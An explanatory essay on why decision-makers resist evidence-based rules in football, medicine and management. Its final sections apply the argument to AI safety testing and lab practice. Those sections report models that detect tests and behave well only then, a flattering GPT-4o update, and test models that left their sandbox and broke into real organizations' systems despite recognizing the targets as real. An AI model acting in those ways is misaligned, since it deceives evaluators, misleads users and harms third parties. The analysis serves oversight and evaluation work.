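Separating the two explanations would require changing a coach's job security without changing his team or his ability. Suppose a league made every team guarantee its coach's job for three years. A coach who kicks because he dislikes any fall in his chance of winning would keep kicking, while one who kicks to protect his job would go for it more often, then become cautious again as the guarantee ran out. The study should follow the same coaches throughout, so that differences between bold and cautious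 people don't distort the result.

Now that going for it on fourth and 1 is normal, there is another way to test whether coaches mainly protect their reputations or mainly dislike uncertainty in the game. When the calculation slightly favors a kick, coaches protecting their reputations should go for it anyway because that is the new custom, while coaches who dislike uncertainty should still kick, whatever other coaches do.

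Why a coach is cautious affects what the owner should do. If the coach fears for his job, the owner can promise not to hold a sensible fourth-down attempt against him if it fails, but the coach has to believe the promise. It would do little for a coach who is cautious by temperament, so the owner would have to hire someone bolder or have someone else make the fourth-down decisions.

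## Why is failure under a new rule blamed more than failure under the old one?

A football team owner who promises not to hold a failed fourth-down try against his coach is trying to remove a blame asymmetry, the extra blame people get when an unusual choice fails. A fairly small asymmetry is enough to leave the decision-maker worse off for using a better rule.

### How much extra blame it takes

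Suppose a manager makes the same kind of decision many times. The old rule succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 55%. A success is worth 1 to the manager, in pay, reputation or anything else he cares about, and a failure under the old rule costs him 1. Call the cost of a failure under the new rule c. His average result per decision is then:

old rule: 0.50 × 1 − 0.50 × 1 = 0

new rule: 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × c

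The new rule is better for him only while 0.45 × c is less than 0.55, so c has to stay below 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22. If people blame him about 22% more for failing with the new rule than with the old one, its advantage to him is gone. At 50% more, he loses 0.125 per decision by using it.

The organization's interests haven't changed. If each success earns it $1 million and each failure loses it $1 million, the old rule breaks even over 100 decisions and the new one earns $10 million. The organization gives up that $10 million when the manager sensibly keeps the old rule to protect himself.

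Extra credit for successes would help offset the extra blame. If each failure under the new rule counts 1.5 against the manager, he breaks even when each success is worth about 1.23 to him. But often nobody notices a success, because nothing happened. If successes are worth nothing to him, the new rule, which prevents a tenth of failures, becomes worse for him once c passes 0.50 / 0.45, or 1.11. A rule that halved failures would stay better for him until c reached 2.

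Fourth down is even harder because the better choice can fail more often. In Romer's 2-yard-line example, the touchdown try fails 55% of the time, while the field goal almost never misses. An owner who counts failures instead of points will think worse of a coach who goes for the touchdown, even if the owner blames every failure equally.

### Judging a choice by its result

People find it hard to ignore the result when they judge a decision, so employers may fault the choice of a new rule when it fails, even if the choice was right. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man had a painful heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor went ahead. The students rated the doctor's thinking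 on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven still rated the successful decisions higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could remember an earlier rating and repeat it. The gap between ratings of successful and failed decisions was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The gap was still 0.64 standard deviations among people who said outcomes should not count.

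These experiments compare good results with bad ones but don't compare customary choices with unusual ones. Outcome bias alone would favor the new rule, because it fails less often. Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments comes closer to a blame asymmetry. On a scale from −30 to 30, forty students rated the thinking of a man who could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, worth $240 on average. He would learn the gamble's result whichever he chose.

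| The man's choice | Gamble wins | Gamble loses |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the gamble | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Takes the $200 | 9.3 | 15.1 |

The gambler's rating differed by 14 points depending on the outcome, and the cautious man's by about six. Even the gambler who won scored slightly below the cautious man who learned that he had missed $300. Outside a laboratory, people seldom learn what they missed, so the cautious choice would probably look even better.

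This preference depended on the $200 being certain. When the choice was between a 25% chance of $200 and a 20% chance of $300, the students gave their highest rating to the man who chose the 20% chance and won. An old rule that fails half the time offers no certainty, so the result with a certain $200 applies better to a near-certain field goal than to most office decisions.

Some extra suspicion of a new rule is also reasonable. Suppose a board knows from thousands of cases that the old rule succeeds 50% of the time. It thinks the new rule's true rate is equally likely to be 65% or 45%, which averages 55%. The board should lower its estimate for the new rule to about 53% after one failure, 51% after two in a row, and below 50% only after a third. It learns nothing new from a failure under the old rule. Failures should therefore count for more against the new rule, but one is not enough to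 justify going back to the old one. Baron and Hershey add that results are useful evidence when the person judging a decision knows less than the decision-maker did, as boards usually do.

### Why one loss can end an experiment

Coaches judge their own decisions by results too. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2015) found in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* that National Basketball Association (NBA) coaches changed strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the game was very close. One of the researchers reports in *The Blame Game*, published in Behavioral Scientist, that coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, based on more than 20,000 games. Yet teams that lost by one point and teams that won by one point had nearly the same record over the five games before and after.

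Coaches even reacted to the other team's luck at free throws, which are unguarded shots that coaches can barely influence. When opponents made 80% of them instead of 70%, coaches were about half a percentage point more likely to change their starters. *Replication* (2023) confirmed the NBA result and extended it to women's professional basketball, college basketball and the NFL, although the bias had weakened over time in some cases.

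This bias makes coaches change too readily, which looks like the opposite of clinging to an old rule. But the model that Lefgren and his coauthors use suggests how it can protect the old rule anyway. A coach has some odds in mind that his current strategy is the right one, and he should revise them using the final score. A biased coach then counts the result a second time, multiplying the odds by some factor k after a win and dividing by k after a loss:

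odds after a loss = odds before × evidence from the score ÷ k

Suppose two coaches each lose so narrowly that the score is no evidence either way, but the same bias leads both to divide their odds that the rule they followed is right by k = 1.5. The coach who was 90% sure of an old custom is still 86% sure and keeps it, while the coach who was 55% sure of a new rule is now 45% sure and drops it.

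In an experiment by Ratner and Herbst, some students dropped a better option after bad luck. The students chose between two investments, one with a clearly higher expected return, and most picked that one. When they chose again, 23% of those who had done badly switched to the worse investment, compared with 2% of those who had done well (described in an earlier version of Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2011).

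*Updating Beliefs Based on Observed Performance* (Roach and Owens, 2024) found that NFL coaches react strongly to a failed fourth-down try, which leads them to choose worse later in the same game. Most of the effect came from coaches with a background in offense, who the paper suggests may be more accountable for the details of these plays. Romer found no sign of momentum after very bad plays, so a failure gives coaches little reason to stop trying, though they seem to believe in momentum. A punt seldom draws such a strong reaction. If the opponent scores ten plays later, few people trace the points back to the punt.

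### Doctors who follow a rule

People can think less of a doctor just for using a decision aid. *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid* (Arkes, Shaffer and Medow, 2007) reports four experiments in which participants read about a visit to a doctor who either used a computer aid or didn't. Students imagined that they had a possible broken ankle or a blood clot in the leg, and 74 patients in a clinic waiting room judged the ankle case. Some participants read that a prestigious medical center had developed the aid. Every group rated the doctor who used no aid highest for diagnostic ability.

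The fourth experiment used 131 medical students near the end of their training, who should have understood the purpose of such aids better than patients do. Some read about a doctor who followed the aid's advice, and others about one who overruled it by treating the patient more or less aggressively than it advised. Like the patients, they thought the doctor who used no aid was the most able, so a doctor who uses one can't count on colleagues to judge it more favorably.

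In *Why Do Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Based Diagnostic Support System?*, Shaffer, Probst and colleagues (2013) tested whether people object to the computer or to doctors seeking advice at all. People seem to object more to the computer, since they judged professionals more harshly for consulting an algorithm than for consulting a person. Neither set of experiments measured blame after a mistake, but people probably give less benefit of the doubt to a doctor who already seems less able.

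Patients' opinions don't rule out adoption. Most Canadian doctors use the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which cover the same kind of injury as Arkes and colleagues' scenario. A doctor can memorize those rules and apply them during an ordinary examination, so the patient may never know the doctor used them, whereas a program on a screen is harder to hide.

The law can add a financial penalty. US courts have traditionally decided malpractice cases by asking whether the doctor did what competent colleagues customarily do. Suppose nearly every doctor in a city scans patients after a blow to the head, but one doctor follows a rule that exempts a third of these patients, and an exempted patient turns out to have a bleed. The patient's lawyer can call other doctors to testify, truthfully, that they would have ordered a scan. The doctor can show that the rule worked well in thousands of patients, but the court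 is deciding whether the doctor followed customary practice.

A doctor who scans every patient runs much less legal risk than one who uses a new rule to decide whom to scan. The extra radiation might cause a cancer decades later, but no patient could trace it to one scan, and even if one could, the doctor would be protected because scanning was customary. A legal standard based on custom therefore puts the most risk on the first doctors to adopt a new rule, and protects doctors who follow it once most others do.

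Some courts ask instead what a reasonable doctor would have done, which gives research more weight. But jurors still know how the case ended. Lefgren and colleagues cite an experiment in which people acted as jurors in a suit against a therapist with a potentially violent patient. Knowing the outcome changed their views of what the therapist should have foreseen and done.

Fear of lawsuits seems to affect what doctors order, though most of the evidence is self-reported. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, cite a survey in which 93% of US doctors reported some defensive medicine, such as ordering unnecessary scans or antibiotics. They also cite an estimate by the company Jackson Healthcare that defensive medicine accounts for 30% of American health spending. Mello and colleagues put it at 2 to 3% in 2010. Doctors have an interest in blaming lawyers for unnecessary tests,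 so the higher figure deserves particular caution.

### Losing faith in a formula

Even when nobody else will judge them, people give up on a formula more quickly than on a person. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with about 2,400 participants. In the first, participants and a statistical model used the same facts, such as test scores and work experience, to predict how business students had ranked among their classmates. Some participants first watched the model make 15 predictions and saw how far off each one was. Others made 15 predictions of their own, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten predictions or their own, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual rank.

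The model predicted better than the participants, but not very well. It missed the five-percentile target about 82% of the time and the participants about 86%, so it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own predictions. People who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to choose it. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by number of airline passengers, even though their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Participants who saw both methods at work were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 83% of them saw it do better.

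On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 among people who had seen neither method's results and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. People who had seen only their own results were less confident in themselves than the first group (2.47 against 2.70), but that difference could be due to chance. Part of the lost confidence in the model may be a sensible correction, if people had expected it to be nearly perfect. But such a correction can't explain why so many people bet on themselves after seeing the model beat them. Most of those who were equally confident in the model and the human also chose the human.

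In the last study, participants chose between the model's predictions and another person's, which is closer to a board judging how a manager works. As before, watching the model made people less likely to choose it. But they were more willing to bet on the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own, so the people whose judgment a formula would replace may be the most reluctant to use it. Dietvorst (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were more willing to use an imperfect formula when they could adjust its answers slightly.

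Later research found no general dislike of algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people often prefer an algorithm's judgment to a person's. This is consistent with Dietvorst's studies, where participants who hadn't watched the model were also more confident in it than in human predictions. That preference disappeared only among participants who had seen the model make mistakes.

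MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an attempt to reconcile the two findings by pooling 163 studies. The researchers proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a person and don't feel the decision needs to be personal. Patients usually want personal treatment, so people may be less willing to accept AI in medicine than in sales forecasting.

The average aversion to AI is small. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled results from about 76,000 people and found a difference of 0.21 standard deviations against AI. If you picked one person at random who had judged a human and one who had judged an AI, the first would have judged more favorably about 56% of the time. Zehnle and colleagues also think some of the resistance comes from how researchers set up their experiments. In another meta-analysis, Li found a small and decreasing reluctance. Most of this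 work measures whether people accept AI, not how harshly they blame someone who relied on it and failed, so it limits Dietvorst's result but doesn't settle the question of blame.

### Choosing what can be defended

Many managers admit to protecting themselves at their organization's expense. Artinger and colleagues asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had been at least partly defensive, meaning that they chose an option that was safer for themselves over the one that was best for the organization. The average was 2.5. About 80% of managers reported at least one such decision, and 17% said that half or more were defensive.

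One manager thought an outside candidate was better qualified for a job but gave it to an internal candidate because of pressure from superiors. Such pressure appeared in 19% of the examples that managers gave, and a wish to avoid conflict with colleagues or staff appeared in 35%. Unlike doctors, most managers didn't regard legal consequences as an important reason for such choices.

Managers who said their team handled failure badly, for instance by first looking for the person responsible, also reported more defensive decisions. The correlation was 0.31, so how a team handles failure accounts for about a tenth of the differences between managers in defensive decisions. Both answers came from the same questionnaire, so an unhappy manager may have answered everything more negatively.

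The sample could also bias the figure of 2.5 in either direction. Each boss was supposed to pass the invitation down to the next level, and Artinger and colleagues estimate that it reached between 1,500 and 2,700 of the organization's roughly 20,000 managers. They suspect that bosses who expected embarrassing answers didn't forward it, which would make 2.5 an underestimate. Managers with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, which would make it an overestimate.

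A defensive choice can also be something other than the old rule. A manager may hire consultants to approve a decision he has already made, so that he can blame them if it fails, or buy an overpriced investment because everyone else is buying it. The survey also relies on managers' own opinions about which option was best. It is good evidence that self-protection is common, but it can't show how often self-protection keeps a worse rule in use.

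An experiment gives better evidence that the working environment causes some of these choices. Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with uncertainty*, presented 315 managers in a large organization with hypothetical situations. Managers chose defensively more often when it was unsafe to take risks or admit mistakes in the team and the leader also seemed inauthentic. An authentic leader made up for an unsafe team, but made no difference when the team was already safe. The researchers' first estimate was that defensive decisions cost the organization 10.8% of its annual revenue in missed opportunities.

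## When is resistance justified, and does AI safety evidence meet the test?

Some people keep an old rule to protect their careers, but others keep it because they have read the evidence for the new rule and think its supporters overstate it. The second group is sometimes right.

### How certain is the fourth-down advice?

Romer valued fourth-down choices in points, but current public models estimate each option's chance of winning the game. In *Analytics, have some humility*, the statisticians Brill, Yurko and Wyner measured how much those estimates depend on luck in the data. They had 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021 but only 4,101 separate results, because the models learn from who won and all the plays in a game share one winner.

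They used a method called bootstrapping to create 101 alternative histories of football. For each history, they drew games at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and then drew again from the drives (a team's turns with the ball) within each game. They fitted a full model to each history and counted how many models gave the same advice.

In a 2023 game, New England trailed Indianapolis by four points in the third quarter and faced fourth and 3, 17 yards from the goal line. Going for the first down had an estimated 48% chance of success. New England's chance of winning would be 49.9% if the attempt succeeded and 32.5% if it failed, or 40.8% overall, compared with 39.7% for kicking a field goal. Going for it looked 1.1 percentage points better, but kicking came out ahead in 44% of the resampled models, and the 90% interval for the gain ran from −4 to 5 percentage points. A widely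 followed public model had put the gain at 3.6 percentage points and rated going for it a "strong" choice. Coaches usually kick in that position, and the estimates are too uncertain to say with much confidence that the coaches are wrong.

Many fourth-down decisions are still clear. For 2018 to 2022, at least 83% of the resampled models agreed on the best choice in 48% of cases, while fewer than 67% agreed in 27%. Nearly all the choices worth more than four percentage points were clear, but only 13% of fourth downs had that much at stake. About half of those worth one to two points were also clear. In a playoff situation that Brill and colleagues mapped in full, the clear tries were mostly with fewer yards to gain and nearer the opponent's goal line, and the clear punts were with many yards to gain and far from that goal line.

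Doubt about the numbers can justify a single kick, but it is a poor defense of coaches in general because it would produce mistakes in both directions. When the advice was clear, coaches made the right choice on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked and on 49% of those where they should have gone for it. The method understates the uncertainty because it can't detect errors in the model, such as those caused by rounded distances or missing information about which play the coach has in mind.

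### An accurate rule that may not help

The Canadian CT Head Rule has a different weakness. Morgenstern doesn't dispute its accuracy but wants doctors to stop using it, because a rule is only worth having if it changes what doctors do in ways that benefit patients. In the Canadian trial, scanning did not fall. Doctors missed no important injuries even without the campaign, so there was no safety problem for such a sensitive rule to solve.

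Morgenstern thinks the rule does worse in everyday practice. Doctors now apply it to almost anyone who falls, not only to the patients it covers, so everyone aged 65 or over "fails" on age alone and gets a scan. A reader who replied to Morgenstern had learned to use the rule only to rule out a scan the doctor was already considering. Morgenstern answered that doctors are very likely to misuse such one-way rules as orders to scan.

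The rule's defenders can reply that scanning was already about as low as the rule could bring it when the trial began, and that misuse is a reason to teach the rule properly. Sakamoto (2026), in *Rethinking Head Computed Tomography (CT) in the Emergency Department*, lists use on the wrong patients as a recurrent pitfall. *Impact of the Canadian CT head rule* describes an emergency department that gave doctors the rule and a simplified version of its original entry criteria, for use with care-home residents who had fallen. The proportion scanned fell from 57.0% of 233 patients to 37.3% of 241 a year later. Morgenstern gives no comparable figures for the harm in everyday practice, and they can't be taken from the Canadian trial, which counted only patients who met the entry criteria.

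But the care-home study and the programs at Kaiser Permanente and in Cincinnati had no control groups. Kharel and colleagues found a second randomized trial, of a program that added feedback on doctors' scanning to reminders about the rule. Scanning went from 41.5% to 39.8% with the program and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it, a difference too small to count as a reduction. A doctor can therefore reasonably doubt that a campaign for the rule will reduce scanning, but has much less reason to order a scan for fear that the rule will miss a serious bleed.

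### A checklist in eight hospitals and in a hundred

Surgical checklists had a more promising start. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items for the surgical team to confirm aloud at set points in an operation. *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reported results from introducing it at eight hospitals in eight countries. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%. Britain began a national program within weeks. But the study compared each hospital only with its own past, so other changes could have contributed.

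The Canadian province of Ontario then told its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. In *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) compared outcomes at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after each adopted a checklist, covering more than 200,000 operations. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

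That result rules out a fall in deaths as large as the near halving in the first study, but it doesn't show that checklists are useless. The change in the odds of death was likely between a 20% fall and a 3% rise. If the small observed fall was real, it meant about 60 fewer deaths in three months.

Ontario hospitals may also have used the checklist less than their records suggest. Nearly all the large community hospitals reported using it in 99 or 100% of operations, which the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape considered unlikely, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. They also note that Ontario required no team training, and that staff in the earlier studies may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were watching.

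In 2015, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues reported a randomized trial at two Norwegian hospitals in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical departments started using the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, or 8.4 percentage points, in operations where staff completed the whole checklist. The fall was 7.5 points across all operations after the start, including those where staff skipped some or all of it. The overall fall in deaths, from 1.6% to 1.0%, could have been due to chance. The checklist probably helps teams that use it properly, but ordering staff to report using it achieves much less.

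### Managers who thought they knew better

People who resist a rule often say they know things it leaves out. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2017), in *Discretion in Hiring*, tested this claim at 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-center work. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked.

The typical worker left after 99 days, and the firms paid for weeks of training, so turnover was expensive. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%. The researchers then measured how often each manager overrode the test by hiring a lower-rated applicant while a better-rated one went unhired. On average, managers did this 22% of the times they could have. Managers who overrode the test more often made hires who left sooner, and each standard deviation increase in the override rate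 was associated with stays about 6% shorter. If managers had overridden the test only when they noticed something valuable, those who did it most should have made the best hires.

Managers passed over some applicants who were then hired at the same location in a later month. The greens among them stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them. The managers weren't accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher output either, since overrides brought no gain in output at the six firms that measured it.

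Hoffman and colleagues couldn't see job offers, so some apparent overrides may have been cases where a better-rated applicant turned the job down. The result held when they kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, so refusals are less likely to explain it. In the jobs they studied, managers' confidence in their own judgment was a poor reason to overrule the test, though the researchers warn that managers' judgment may be worth more in skilled jobs.

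### Four tests for a skeptic

These cases suggest four questions to ask before resisting a new rule, or before dismissing someone who does:

1. **Is the gain larger than the error?** New England's fourth and 3 fails this test, while many shorter fourth downs pass.
2. **Has anyone tried the rule in ordinary use?** The surgical checklist did far better in eight studied hospitals than across Ontario.
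3. **Does the measured outcome matter?** The head rule catches nearly every important injury, but the hospitals were trying to reduce scans.
4. **Who bears the cost?** In Sialkot, the cutters who advised against the new die would have lost wages by using it.

The answer to the last question also affects how much evidence a person will demand. Suppose a precaution costs C and has probability p of preventing harm worth H. It is worth taking when p × H is greater than C. If C is $1 million and H is $50 million, the break-even probability is 2%. But if the organization deciding would suffer only a tenth of the harm, its break-even probability is 20%. It will therefore sincerely consider the evidence too weak in many cases where the people at risk would not.

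### How AI safety evidence compares

AI labs can run far more tests than doctors or coaches, but other features of AI make the results harder to use.

| | Fourth downs | CT Head Rule | Safety tests of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials | 4,101 games | 5,828 patients to build and validate it | Thousands of runs, often on few scenarios |
| Time until you know the result | Seconds for the play, hours for the game | Usually within 30 days | Minutes in a test, perhaps never for harm in use |
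| How common the bad outcome is | About half of tries at fourth and 3 fail | About 1 in 10 patients on the trial's usable forms had an important injury | From common to never yet seen |
| How long the result stays useful | Years, unless the game changes | Decades so far | Often only until the next model |
| Can the subject react to the test? | No | Doctors can, injuries can't | Increasingly, yes |

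The number of runs can mislead in the same way as the number of football plays. Suppose a lab runs 25 scenarios 400 times each, for 10,000 runs. Runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, and ρ measures how alike, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m runs per scenario, the equivalent number of independent runs is:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ, the correlation between repeated runs of the same scenario, is 0.2, the 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 124 independent runs. For a model that fails 10% of the time, the margin of error grows from about 0.6 percentage points to more than 5. Adding new scenarios would reduce it much more than repeating the existing ones.

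Rare harms are even harder to measure. If a model never fails in 10,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned to summarize the science. A failure that affected one in a million of those users each week would affect at least 700 people a week, but a test of 10,000 runs would almost certainly miss it. For the worst harms, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, researchers have no outcomes to count, so they must measure something that might lead to them, such as how much a model helps a novice.

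Labs also get incomplete feedback from actual use. A lab knows within minutes whether a model gave a dangerous answer in a test, but it may never learn what a real user did with a similar answer. The Canadian team, by contrast, could check hospital records for head injuries that doctors had missed.

Results go out of date at different speeds depending on what they show. Bengio and colleagues report that in about a year, the programming tasks AI agents could reliably finish grew from ones that take a person under ten minutes to ones that take about half an hour, and agents have gone well beyond that since. A finding that models can't do something dangerous may therefore hold for only months, while a finding that they can usually stays relevant. Even then, a lab still has to check whether its next model has the same fault.

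The most serious problem, which has no equivalent in football, is that models can behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real cases but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those. The lab will measure a failure rate of about 2%, and running ten times as many tests will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 10%.

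Doctors can also behave differently under observation, which is why the Canadian neck team's unannounced extra year of data was useful. A lab can similarly study how a model behaves in real use, with protections for users' privacy, but only after releasing the model.

### Which findings pass

A finding that a model does something harmful can pass the tests fairly easily. In the earlier example, a model refuses dangerous requests only in English. A lab can try hundreds of differently worded requests, and if the model refuses 95% of them in English and 40% in the other language, the gap is far larger than the error. The experiment closely resembles what a real user would do, and the measured outcome, a dangerous answer, is close to the harm itself. A lab with this evidence has little reason to wait for more, just as a coach has little reason to punt on a clear fourth and 1.

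Test detection doesn't weaken this kind of finding much, because a model that behaves well when it recognizes a test would make the fault look smaller than it is. Skeptics have a better argument when the scenario is elaborate and artificial, because a model might treat it as fiction and do something it would not do in real use. A finding from such a scenario justifies a more realistic test before an expensive change.

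A remedy needs its own evidence, beyond evidence that the problem exists. Researchers had good evidence that many head scans were unnecessary, but this didn't prove that the head rule would reduce them. Similarly, proof that a model gives dangerous answers in one language doesn't prove that a particular filter will stop them, or that it will leave harmless requests alone. Labs can test this more easily than hospitals can, because they can apply a filter to a random share of requests and compare the results within days.

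Finding no problems in tests before release is not yet sufficient evidence that a model is safe, because the harms may be too rare for the tests to find and the model may have recognized that it was being tested. Predictions about the behavior of much more capable models are also insufficient, because nobody can try them in use. The evidence that safety frameworks reduce harm is insufficient too. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, but that number is closer to a measure of adoption, like Ontario's reported compliance, than to a measure of harm, like its death rate.

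A claim that fails these tests is unproven, but that is a weaker reason for inaction in AI than in football. A coach who waits another season for better data loses a fraction of a win. When an AI lab waits, it saves the cost of a precaution, while much of the possible harm falls on people outside the lab. Several AI companies accepted this reasoning in 2025, when they added safeguards because testing could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons.

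Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", since waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. The risk of entrenchment is smaller when a precaution imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, such as delaying one feature or limiting who can use it. A lab can reasonably take such a step on weaker evidence than a permanent rule would require, provided it sets a date to check whether the step is working.

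## Which safety findings have changed what AI labs do?

AI labs have promised in writing to take many precautions. Outsiders can read those promises and the labs' published reports on keeping them, but they seldom see what happens inside a lab when a test goes badly. Researchers have therefore mostly assessed the documents, and outsiders know about particular decisions largely from a few episodes that the labs described themselves.

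### What researchers have counted

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking their own models to find faults, protecting unreleased models from theft, and reporting what their models can and can't do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording. They searched what each company had published by the end of 2024 and gave it a point for each question where its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

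The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff. The top six were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the lab's safeguards.

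A zero means Wang and colleagues found no evidence, not that a company left its weights unprotected. Companies have good reason to keep their security arrangements secret, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Some signatories hardly develop models. A high score is ambiguous too, because the company might have done the same things without signing.

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework, and a few others joined them later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues found 12 published frameworks, so at least four of the companies hadn't published one. They scored the 12 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the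 best practices of all the others would have scored 54%, so higher scores were achievable.

Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for steps as large as pausing development, and often don't make clear who would decide. A lab that has promised only to consider a pause can carry on without breaking its promise. Stelling and colleagues also found that some labs had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

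These scores cover only what the labs wrote, not whether they do it in practice. The difference has begun to matter legally because California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*).

### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

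A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

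Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users approve of 50% of honest answers and 80% of flattering ones. If user ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest answer gets 0.77 and the flattering one 0.62. If they make up half, the honest answer gets 0.65 and the flattering one 0.70. The flattering answer scores higher once ratings count for more than 40% of the total, even though nobody intended to reward flattery.

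Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and so did its A/B test, which measured how a small number of users responded to the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and no launch test measured it. OpenAI's guidelines discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the launch process.

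OpenAI relied on the favorable data despite the testers' doubts and launched the new version. It completed the release on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Afterward, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to block launches over faults such as deception or a bad personality, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it keeps this promise, because they may never hear about a blocked launch.

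The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated tests and A/B data over its testers. His view need not conflict with the long record of formulas matching or beating expert judgment, because in those comparisons both sides were predicting the same outcome. Here, the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, while some testers had noticed a change that none of the metrics measured. But this is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine, so outsiders can't tell how reliable their unease is. A direct test for sycophancy is a better remedy than a general rule to trust the testers.

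### Tests that reached the real internet

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test and gained access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company responded on July 23 by stopping all its cybersecurity tests and starting to search 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that Claude, its AI model, had reached the internet. By the next day, it had found three incidents.

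In the tests, a model had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left a connection open. In six runs, the models broke into the real systems of three organizations. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, which provided the test environment, had noticed, and neither had the two organizations that Anthropic was able to reach.

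The earliest incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for up to three months without knowing it. In four of the six runs, the model continued even though its written reasoning identified the target as real. Occasional spot checks would probably have missed these runs, since a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Even the full search missed a fourth incident, which Anthropic found later while preparing files for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models.

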